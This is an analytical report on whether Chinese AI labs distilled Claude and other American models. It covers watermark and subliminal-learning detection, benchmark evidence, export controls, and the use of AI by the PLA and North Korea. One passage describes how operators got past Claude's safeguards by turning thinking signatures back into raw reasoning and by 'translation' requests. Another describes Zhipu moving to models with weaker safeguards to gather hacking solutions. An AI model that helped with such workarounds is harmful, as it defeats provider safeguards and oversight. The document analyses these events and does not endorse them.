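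Claude's answers probably carried no watermark when Moonshot could have used them to train K3, because Moonshot launched the model in July 2026 and Anthropic announced the watermark in August. Kimi K3.1 Pro and later models could have learned from watermarked text. But programming was a main target of the reported campaigns, and code carries less of the watermark because it leaves little freedom in the choice of words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark may also be unreliable on some older Claude models if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

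Outsiders cannot run the test without Anthropic's help, because it needs text written under the secret key. Anthropic plans to offer a service that checks whether Claude wrote a given text. This check could expose relaying more easily than distillation. If a Chinese company's service returned long answers with Claude's full watermark, Claude probably wrote them.

Providers could also design marks for student models to inherit. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a stand-in student to choose the words most likely to leave a detectable mark after training. These marks were easier to detect than ordinary watermarks for the same loss of quality, even when the researchers did not know the real student's design.

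### Hidden traits

In 2025, researchers found that a teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model through text unrelated to the trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete any answer containing something other than numbers and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

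A provider could in principle plant an odd preference in its model and look for it in rivals' models. But in the original experiments, the teacher and student usually had to share a base model for a preference to transfer. Kimi and Claude have different base models, so the absence of a planted preference in Kimi would be almost no evidence of whether Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers.

Newer results weaken that requirement, but the test is still impractical. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, data, size or design. But the effect can be much smaller across model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named cats in a few percent of its answers, while a Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%.

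The effect also depends on how the student is trained and tested. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student named wolves in 50% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they updated all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. An outsider testing a Chinese model would not know which opening instructions or training method the developer used.

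### Strong public scores and weak private ones

Some people infer distillation from a model's scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 did well on familiar public tests and worse on held-out or hacking tests, as a model that had shallowly copied another might. The Decoder linked K3's weak hacking score to the fact that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, which would leave few answers to those requests to copy.

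Distillation is a plausible explanation for uneven test results, since distilled models can do poorly when a problem takes an unfamiliar form. But at least three other explanations would also account for them.

| Explanation | Where scores should be weak |
|---|---|
| Distillation from Claude | Subjects in which Claude refuses requests, and unfamiliar forms of practised problems |
| Tuning to public tests | Private tests in any subject |
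| Less computing power | Long or difficult tasks, public or private |
| Less training in security | Hacking, public or private |

V4 Pro's weak result on PortBench does not fit the argument about refusals, because Claude will rewrite an ordinary program in another language for any customer. Tuning to public tests explains the result at least as well as distillation does, and a shortage of computing power could have contributed.

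OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same profile as V4 Pro. In CAISI's tests, it came within three percentage points of V4 Pro on graduate-level science, fixing software bugs, PortBench and a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI may have distilled it from a larger model of its own, but nobody would take its scores as evidence that OpenAI copied a rival. Small or cheaply trained models may simply do best on the kinds of problem that developers train them on most.

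K3 could have been weak at hacking because Moonshot gave it too little security training, whether or not it also learned from Claude. This is a strong rival explanation, since K3.1 Pro became worse at writing exploits when Moonshot removed security material.

If, for illustration, 80% of distilled models and 60% of other models from companies trying to catch up had an uneven profile, finding such a profile would raise even odds of distillation only to 4 to 3. A more informative test would compare a model's scores on closely matched tasks that differ mainly in whether Claude answers them, such as explaining a software flaw and exploiting it. A sudden drop where Claude starts to refuse would be evidence of distillation if models known to have had no access to Claude's answers did not show the same drop.

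## How much Chinese progress depends on American models

The best Chinese models would probably trail American ones by more if Chinese companies had no access to American models, but nobody has measured how much more. The few published estimates combine the effect of distillation with that of other American help, such as smuggled chips. American companies and the US government restricted access several times in 2026, but these restrictions were a poor test because Chinese companies got around most of them and the only near-total block lasted three weeks at most.

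### What each side claims

American officials describe distillation as the core of Chinese companies' development and the main reason the gap has narrowed. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* supports this view by arguing that China lacks the chips and centralised talent to rival the best American developers, so its models should not be able to stay this close without help.

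People familiar with Chinese developers call distillation one factor among several. In its essay *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital credits Chinese companies with world-class researchers and strong base models, but argues that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong base model to one near the frontier.

If a model's large gains come from learning from its own attempts, as the Zyphra researcher argued, leading developers may no longer need distillation much. Without Claude, Moonshot would then progress somewhat more slowly, but its models would keep most of their ability.

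Other analysts think computing power matters more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said in July that China was keeping the gap to six to eight months only by relying more on American technology. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he cites the White House's statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand as well as on distilled data. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop distillation. He would cut off China's access to computing power instead, because distillation replaces only part of the training process.

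Some of this disagreement is about how to divide the credit. Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of programming tasks. The developer's own post-training would raise that to 50%, training on American models' answers alone would raise it to 45%, and the two together would raise it to 60%. The American answers account for 25 of the 40 points gained if they are counted first, but only 10 if they are counted after the developer's own post-training. An official could therefore call distillation the main cause of this model's improvement, while an engineer could call it a supplement. The 10-point figure is the one that matters for the lag, because the model would score 50% instead of 60% without the American answers.

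### Estimates of the lag without American help

The most specific published estimate comes from Anthropic, whose essay about AI leadership in 2028 says that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The two figures imply that distillation and evading chip controls together shorten China's lag by 6 to 18 months. Anthropic does not separate the effect of distillation from that of chips.

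The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives larger numbers. It describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which smuggled chips and stolen American advances keep China one to two years behind instead of four to five. Even one to two years is longer than the gap recent benchmarks suggest, so the post may be describing a broader kind of lead. It, too, does not separate the effect of distillation from the effect of the other methods.

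The effects of chips and distillation depend on each other, so they can't simply be added up. A company short of chips can save computing power by training on a stronger model's answers, so losing both might set it back more than the two separate losses combined. But those answers are of little use without a capable base model, which takes chips to train.

Chinese companies would also replace what they lost. They could pay people to write examples, rely more on reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, or distil open-weight models, including one another's. These substitutes take time and money, but their availability makes it unlikely that distillation alone accounts for a year or more of the leading companies' position. A few months is a more plausible guess, though no public experiment supports a precise figure.

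### Whether Chinese gains follow American releases

If Chinese companies depend mainly on distillation, their models should improve soon after American companies release better models to distill. The America First Policy Institute argues that this has happened. It says the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, which fits a repeated cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation.

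The gap has been less steady than that argument requires. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that studies American technological competitiveness, estimated the American lead from a chart by Epoch AI. The lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 was 5 points ahead of Kimi K3. SCSP is as worried about distillation as the institute is, but it warns that a narrowing gap does not show what caused it.

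The smallest of these gaps came with DeepSeek-R1, even though OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, the model R1 was trying to match. If Chinese progress depended mainly on copying reasoning, a larger gap would be expected there.

A constant lag would not be strong evidence that Chinese developers rely on copying American models. Two countries whose developers improve at the same speed will stay the same distance apart whether or not one copies the other. A follower also learns from published research and from seeing which goals are achievable.

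Release dates are also weak evidence of dependence, because a Chinese launch on almost any date would follow a recent American release. Kimi K3 came out 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8, 37 days after Fable 5 and 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, according to scaling01. Moonshot could hardly have learned much from Sol in a week, but it had time to use answers from Opus 4.8 in post-training. If American companies released a notable model every three weeks on average, at random times, a Chinese launch on any given day would have about a 90% chance of falling within seven weeks after one.

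### The restrictions of 2026

If distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, the lag should grow when access to American models becomes harder. Companies tried several restrictions in 2026, and the government briefly imposed a much stricter one.

Anthropic's most direct defence was to stop returning Claude's raw reasoning. It sent customers a "thinking signature" instead, a reference that its own system uses to find the reasoning later in a conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning. Another operator asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Anthropic says it is introducing new defences.

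Sellers in China's grey market also get around identity checks. Lawfare reports that they supply foreign phone numbers and forged documents, and that some agents travel to low-income countries to recruit people who will pass a check in person. Some Chinese users pay 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and sell customers' conversations to model developers. Students, programmers and hobbyists also buy from this market, so it would survive even if every AI company stopped doing so.

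Restrictions like these may have to be nearly perfect to have much effect. Anthropic says it found in its own research significant gains in programming, agent work and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. If it had blocked 99% of the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, 1.5 million would have remained, almost twice the number of examples in the main fine-tuning stage of DeepSeek-R1. A company that chose those exchanges well might have kept most of the benefit.

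The strictest measure was the export controls that the US government placed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. According to Lawfare, the controls probably would have prevented distillation of these models, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using them. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. Fable 5 had been public only since 9 June, so the block cannot have lasted more than three weeks. The Opus models remained available throughout, and Z.ai was collecting Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning in June. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so its long pre-training run must have ended by then.

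The United States has not yet sanctioned the companies themselves. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist. The administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to Lawfare.

The lag did not clearly grow after these measures. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on Epoch's index, and that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on 23 April, exactly six months before K3.1 Pro came out. That is longer than the four months that its position on the Progress Index suggested. Compared with the Chinese models of early summer, K3.1 Pro was further behind on one measure and closer on another:

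| Measure | Lag in June or July 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Kimi K3, preliminary) | 6 months |
| Progress Index, when the weights came out | 95 days (Kimi K3) | 64 days |
| AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months (GLM-5.2) | About 4.5 months |

These figures are evidence against a large, immediate effect, but they do not refute the officials' claim, because Chinese companies kept collecting millions of answers and could still train on those they had saved. The best sign that the restrictions hurt is still the anonymous report that they slowed Moonshot and helped delay GLM-5.5.

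### Computing power and the nine-month forecast

Ahmed forecasts a lag of up to nine months because of export controls, the crackdown on distillation, and the immaturity of Chinese chips and software.

American AI developers have far more resources than Chinese ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years (about $18 billion a year) with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's computing deficit as large and growing, and distillation as one of three ways Chinese developers try to make up for it.

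Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues, by contrast, that withholding computing power cannot preserve a lead, because the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening chip controls. The gap did narrow, though two or three months is shorter than most estimates. But the argument does not address how Chinese companies narrowed it. If they made up for missing chips by using smuggled ones and training on Claude's answers, the controls may have worked as intended and still failed to preserve the lead.

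A nine-month lag in 2027 would therefore not show how much distillation had mattered, since Ahmed's three causes would all have contributed. The pattern of delays would be more informative. A chip shortage should delay new base models and make large models slow or expensive to use. Losing access to American models to distill from should show up first in post-training, in skills such as programming and agent work, and should hurt heavy users of Claude, such as Alibaba, more than lighter users.

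### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

If Chinese labs gained new abilities mainly through distillation, abilities found only in restricted American models should reach China late, because outsiders cannot collect answers from a model they cannot use. Anthropic's Mythos models offer the best available test. Anthropic said in its September report that it had seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. It was released in October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which is no longer than the usual lag.

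This is strong evidence that Moonshot did not build K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by copying Mythos. However, Anthropic's report covers activity only up to August, and the company can count only what it detects. Someone with approved access could also have passed on Mythos's answers. But few organisations had that access, and a campaign as large as those seen elsewhere would have been hard to hide among so few.

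Moonshot could still have learned from weaker American models such as Claude Opus if, as Anthropic says, general reasoning carries over to hacking. In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic predicted that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner. K3.1 Pro's result is consistent with that prediction, but it is equally consistent with Moonshot's own explanation that the gains came from more post-training.

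Mythos was also not the only model with this ability. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, almost as often as Mythos Preview. Writing exploits for the Chrome browser would be a better test, because Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model at it in May, but AISI did not test K3.1 Pro on it.

A Chinese company has tried to distil hacking skill directly. Before it released GLM-5.3, Zhipu (Z.ai) used public collections of software flaws to write capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then set out to collect solutions from an American model:

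1. It first tried Fable, but gave up because of the model's safeguards.
2. It moved to the top model of another leading American company and had that model solve the challenges.
3. It used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to evaluate and grade the solutions.

Zhipu's employees chose the last two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Even if one company's strict safeguards protect its own model, a developer may therefore still be able to get the skill from a competitor's model or an older one. This also weakens the Mythos test, because a developer does not need to distil the model that is best at hacking if a less capable one will provide solutions. But Anthropic attributes the campaign to Zhipu, and no public evidence connects it to K3.1 Pro. Anthropic does not say how many solutions Zhipu collected or whether they improved GLM-5.3.

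### If American companies slowed down

The question became more pressing in 2026, when several technology leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for developers to "pace" the frontier, or slow their research to leave more time for safety. Whether China would then overtake the United States depends on where Chinese progress comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide its sources into two groups. The homegrown sources are domestic computing power, talent and data. The American-derived sources are smuggled chips, distillation, practice environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and Chinese engineers' use of American models in their work.

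Today's lag cannot reveal the proportions, as a simple model shows. Let Chinese models improve each month by

h + k × gap,

where h is the progress that Chinese companies would make without newer American models to learn from, and k is the share of the gap that they close each month by learning from those models. Suppose American models gain 2 points a month on some index and lead by 12 points, a lag of six months. The lag stays constant if h is 1.8 and k is 1.7%, and also if h is 0.5 and k is 12.5%. An observer would see no difference until American companies slowed down.

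| Source of Chinese progress | American speed falls by half | American progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly homegrown (h = 1.8) | China draws level in about 13 months | China draws level in about 6 months |
| Mostly learned from American models (h = 0.5) | China never draws level; the gap settles at 4 points | China draws level in about 11 months |

If Chinese progress depends on distillation as much as some officials say, slowing American development is safer than it looks, because Chinese companies would slow down too. A long slowdown would be more worrying if those companies have outgrown distillation.

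The share of Chinese progress that comes from distillation hardly matters for a short pause. If American progress stopped for one month, the lead would shrink from 12 points to about 10 whether that share is large or small. Abu Baker argues that the United States could pause for a month without risking its lead, and on these assumptions that is right.

Stopping distillation could matter a great deal in a longer slowdown. Suppose American progress ran at half speed and distillation were completely blocked. If Chinese progress came mostly from American inputs, the American lead would grow from 12 points to 18 within a year. If it were mostly independent, China would still catch up, in about 15 months instead of 13. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is easier to address than the other American-derived inputs.

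The model leaves out a lot. Smuggled chips count towards h, because they keep working when American research slows. A much stronger teacher does not always help a student more, so k would not stay constant. And if American companies slowed their research but kept releasing better models they had already trained, Chinese companies would have new models to distill from for some time.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could slow down without falling behind, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American company has around 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The company could therefore give up much of its speed and still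 keep pace. But he calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by distilling models or stealing their weights, and he would use the time gained by slowing down to secure the companies against both.

Others doubt that China could overtake the United States. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since the case for reaching an agreement with China first assumes that China might otherwise pull ahead. That assumption is weakest for a slowdown of a few months. Over several years, China could build more of its own chips and raise h, which would make the present lag an even poorer guide to whether it could overtake.

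## What the Chinese military and North Korea build and what they borrow

There is no public evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or any North Korean institution has trained a frontier model. The PLA orders commercial Chinese models, and its researchers train small ones for specific tasks, sometimes on answers from American models. North Korean scientists have published work on far smaller systems, while North Korean hackers and fraudsters rely on foreign companies' models.

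### What the Chinese military buys

Much of what outsiders know about the PLA's use of AI comes from its requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Among other things, PLA units wanted software to advise commanders, find ships and submarines, and make or detect deepfakes. Most of the budgets were relatively small, and units often wanted delivery within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and think the PLA was mainly experimenting. A contractor could adapt an existing model within those budgets and deadlines, but could not build a frontier model.

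More recent requests often name the model. McFaul and Bresnick describe several in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Others come from a joint investigation by two US House committees, summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, open to local adaptation | GLM |
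| March 2025 | A cyber range for training personnel | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Tools for writing software and building agents, without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
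| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

The Chinese military at first favoured DeepSeek. In October 2025 Reuters reported a dozen military tenders that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen. Part of the appeal may be political, since people in China present the company's success as a victory for "algorithmic sovereignty", according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

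That sovereignty is incomplete. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 request is almost certainly a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on examples from R1 and published with "70B" in its name. A PLA laboratory was therefore asking for American chips to run a model that an American company had pre-trained.

These requests show what a unit wanted, but not whether a supplier delivered it or whether it worked. Reuters could not determine whether companies had built all the products in the records it reviewed. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The two cyber range entries may concern the same project, since both buyers asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

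The PLA's choice of suppliers also points to borrowing. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* studied 338 organisations that supplied the PLA with AI and found that nearly three-quarters were firms reporting no state ownership. Those firms won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two types of supplier, but the top individual suppliers were still mostly organisations that had always served the military.

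### What military researchers train

PLA researchers train models themselves, but the published ones are small and specialised. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). The clearest case of borrowing comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing, whose researchers wanted software to summarise computer code but could not send classified material to an outside company. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used them to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

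The Jamestown Foundation reports that, by the researchers' own account, the small models' summaries were about as accurate, complete and concise as GPT-3.5's. That fits the earlier experiments in which a student model came close to its teacher on one narrow task. But GPT-3.5 was an old model when the paper appeared in 2025, and summarising code is much narrower than general ability. Reuters describes the unit as working on intelligence and cyber warfare, while Jamestown thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which uses unit numbers beginning with 96.

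Other researchers used American models to prepare data. A team at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts social-media posts. A team at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They asked an OpenAI model for eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

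Many of the other papers involve no American model, because "distillation" also means shrinking one's own large network into a smaller one. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video after losing contact with its operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences did the same with a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. Counting such papers as evidence of copying would overstate how much the PLA depends on American AI.

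Jamestown overinterprets at least one paper, from the University of Science and Technology of China, which it presents as an attempt to conceal a model's origins. The paper's title describes a backdoor attack on *federated learning*, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The attacker in such a case hides tampering with the model, not the source of its abilities. A better example from Jamestown is the work of researchers from the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Information Engineering University, who outlined ways to remove a teacher model's watermark while keeping its abilities.

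Chinese journals typically publish papers one to two years after the work is done, so these papers mostly describe experiments with the models of 2023 and 2024. Jamestown calls them a floor for Chinese capabilities. That floor is useful, but the use of GPT-3.5 for summaries suggests that the researchers did not have easy access to a secret frontier model.

### Links between the military and the model companies

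According to the House committees, people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. These visits are the most direct sign of contact between a developer and military hackers. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes cyber espionage, signals intelligence and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the two organisations, but they do not say what the visitors discussed.

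The visitors could have been ordering a special version of a GLM model, asking for technical help or trying out a product. Anyone can download Zhipu's published models, so the visitors did not need a private channel to get them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that in September an American developer found that the newest of these models could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If that is right, Cyberspace Force engineers could have had such a model without training one.

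Other military users get access to a company's model through its website or API. When Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic saw one from a person it thinks was probably affiliated with the PLA. This person had loaded records from a surveillance-camera archive into what looked like Kimi and asked whether one individual was behaving abnormally. Anthropic says the archive covered hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities and the institutes of a state electronics group.

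One probable user is weak evidence about an army of about two million people, but the case suggests that at least one person with sensitive data found a public chatbot more convenient or more capable than anything available at work. The PLA's rules cannot have prevented this, since the data went first to a private company and then abroad.

### The possibility of a secret Chinese programme

McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial companies, not the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models. State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory also train and publish general-purpose models, but these do not lead the Chinese field. The PLA does not publish its classified contracts, so a secret military programme could still exist. It would need chips, electricity and staff.

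The chips in the published requests fall far short. Repeating DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training would take about 7.9 million hours on Nvidia's H800, which calculates at about the same speed as the H100. The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory requested would need

7.9 million / 16 ≈ 494,000 hours, or about 56 years.

In July 2024 another PLA unit asked for a much larger amount, 10 million "core hours" on a supercomputer that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core hour normally means one hour on one core of an ordinary processor. If each server had 64 cores and eight A100s, the unit would have received about 1.25 million A100-hours. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H800, so this would equal about 15% of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. The unit may also have wanted the machine for physics simulations, a common use of supercomputers.

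McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, though they could not estimate how many chips the PLA uses. Small orders from many units do not make a training cluster, because pre-training requires thousands of chips with fast links between them. The government could instead take over part of a cluster belonging to a company or a state data centre. Ten thousand chips would be enough to repeat V4-Pro's training run, and a large state could easily obtain that many.

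Electricity use would not reveal such a project. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 10,000 chips draw 15 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw about 150 megawatts and need substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, but the photographs would not show whose model was running inside.

Staff may be the hardest part to hide. Few people have trained a model of this size, and many of them publish papers and move between well-known companies. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. It would be a similar warning if leading Chinese AI researchers stopped publishing. But they would keep publishing if they did secret work while staying in their usual jobs.

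A separate military team would probably spend a great deal to produce a weaker model than the ones it can download, because the companies already have most of the experienced engineers and large clusters. A secret version of a company's model makes much more sense. The PLA laboratory's order for sixteen H100s and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model closely matches the set-up of the *s1* experiment, which greatly improved such a model in less than half an hour. A military team could train a model on security exercises in the same way. A company could also hand over an unreleased version, such as the Kimi model that Moonshot trained before it removed the cyberattack material.

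How much the lack of evidence is worth depends on whether a real programme would have left any. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that a secret frontier programme exists. If 90% of such programmes would leave no trace in unclassified tenders, finding none lowers the probability only to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 9%.

If only 20% of secret programs could escape every kind of public search, including searches of satellite images, chip shipments and researchers' careers, finding nothing would lower the probability that one exists to about 2%. A wide search therefore provides more evidence about secret work than tenders alone, which provide almost none, but nobody has shown that outsiders have searched all those places thoroughly. The House report has a classified annex, so American officials may know more than they have published.

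The PLA's demand for commercial models is stronger evidence against a superior secret model than the lack of public reports of one. Military buyers have asked for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax for command systems, programming and cyber training, where a better secret model would be useful. This evidence is somewhat weaker because the units that issue public tenders might not have access to a very secret model. Chinese-speaking hackers whom Anthropic caught in a heavily automated espionage campaign were also using a commercial model, Claude. A secret military model well ahead of the companies' best therefore looks unlikely, but defenders should assume that the PLA has private versions of commercial models with extra training in hacking.

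### North Korean research

North Korea has worked on AI for about three decades, mostly on narrow problems. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) surveys journal articles and state media. Early milestones included Eunbyul, a 1998 program that plays the board game Go. Researchers later tried to forecast air pollution and drought, monitor vibration in hydroelectric turbines and detect whether people were wearing masks properly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kim Il Sung University opened a centre in 2014 whose work includes speech and text recognition, and many universities have started AI courses since 2018.

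The most military of the published projects is a simulated battle from 2022. Two researchers used reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek later did for R1. Their software agent earned rewards according to three measures:

- whether it won the battle;
- the number of its shells that hit the enemy, divided by the number it fired;
- the time it survived, divided by the length of the battle.

The second measure suggests that the researchers had artillery fights in mind. They cited work on air combat by a Chinese scholar at a military institution. They used reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek does, but that doesn't show the scale of their project, since the method can also train a small game-playing program on an ordinary computer. None of the projects in the survey is a large language model.

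Researchers have also studied how to reuse other people's models. Ri Jong Hyok, a scholar who probably co-wrote the battle simulation, published a paper in 2023 on *transfer learning*, adapting an existing model to a new task with a small amount of new data. A person of that name at Kim Il Sung University wrote papers with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020. 38 North worries that North Koreans could take a foreign model for detecting objects in aerial settings and retrain it on military ones without the original training data or much computing power.

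A 2016 United Nations resolution prohibits most scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea. According to 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), it is uncertain how much expertise and technology the country still gets from abroad.

The reported Research Center 227 is the best candidate for a unit that combines AI research with hacking. Daily NK bases its report on one source inside North Korea, who described an order Kim Jong Un gave in late February 2025. A year later, 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) mentioned reports that such units were opening near universities that train hackers and programmers. Those reports may come from the same source, so they only weakly confirm the account. Even if the account is accurate, it describes a centre for developing hacking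 techniques, which can use downloaded models instead of training its own.

### A rough estimate of the gap

In NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, a North Korean defector says the main difficulties would be international exchange, internet access and high-performance hardware. There is no reliable public count of the country's AI chips, so any estimate has to start with an assumption.

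The table estimates how long different numbers of H800-class chips would take to repeat three training runs at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved. The last run, 100,000 chips for 90 days, represents training a leading American model. The electricity column is again based on an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Chips | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Leading American run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
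| 100 | 3 years | 9 years | 247 years | 0.15 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 111 days | 11 months | 25 years | 1.5 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 11 days | 33 days | 2.5 years | 15 megawatts |

If North Korea has smuggled in 100 such chips, which is only a guess, it has a thousandth of what the American run uses. With 1,000, it could in principle reproduce a two-year-old Chinese model in about four months. It would also need engineers as good as DeepSeek's, and North Korean researchers have published nothing that suggests experience with training on this scale.

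North Korea's power shortages and poor internet connection are smaller obstacles to training a model than they appear. A small power station can supply a thousand chips, and because developers save a model's progress regularly, a blackout would erase hours of work rather than the whole run. The 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 take up roughly 60 terabytes at about four bytes per token, so a courier could carry them from China on a few hard drives.

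Sanctions are a bigger obstacle for North Korea than a lack of money, because they make it hard to assemble thousands of advanced chips in one place. The FBI held North Korea responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than 250 times the rental value of the chips for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. The obvious way around sanctions is to rent chips abroad, and 38 North has urged cloud companies to screen their customers more carefully. A front company might rent a few chips unnoticed, but it would have more trouble renting 2,000 for two months.

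Running a finished model is far easier than training one. At one byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for the text it is processing. A model with 32 billion parameters fits on one such chip. A hundred chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but they could give North Korean hackers private use of one of the best open-weight models in the world.

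### What North Korean operators do with foreign models

North Korea's best-documented use of AI is to get its programmers remote jobs at foreign companies. Thousands of them work under false identities and send much of their pay to the state. According to 38 North, they use language models to write a CV for each vacancy and to answer questions during interviews. From the third quarter of 2025, investigators saw them use more deepfake images and synthetic voices, including female ones, and AI tools that remove background noise.

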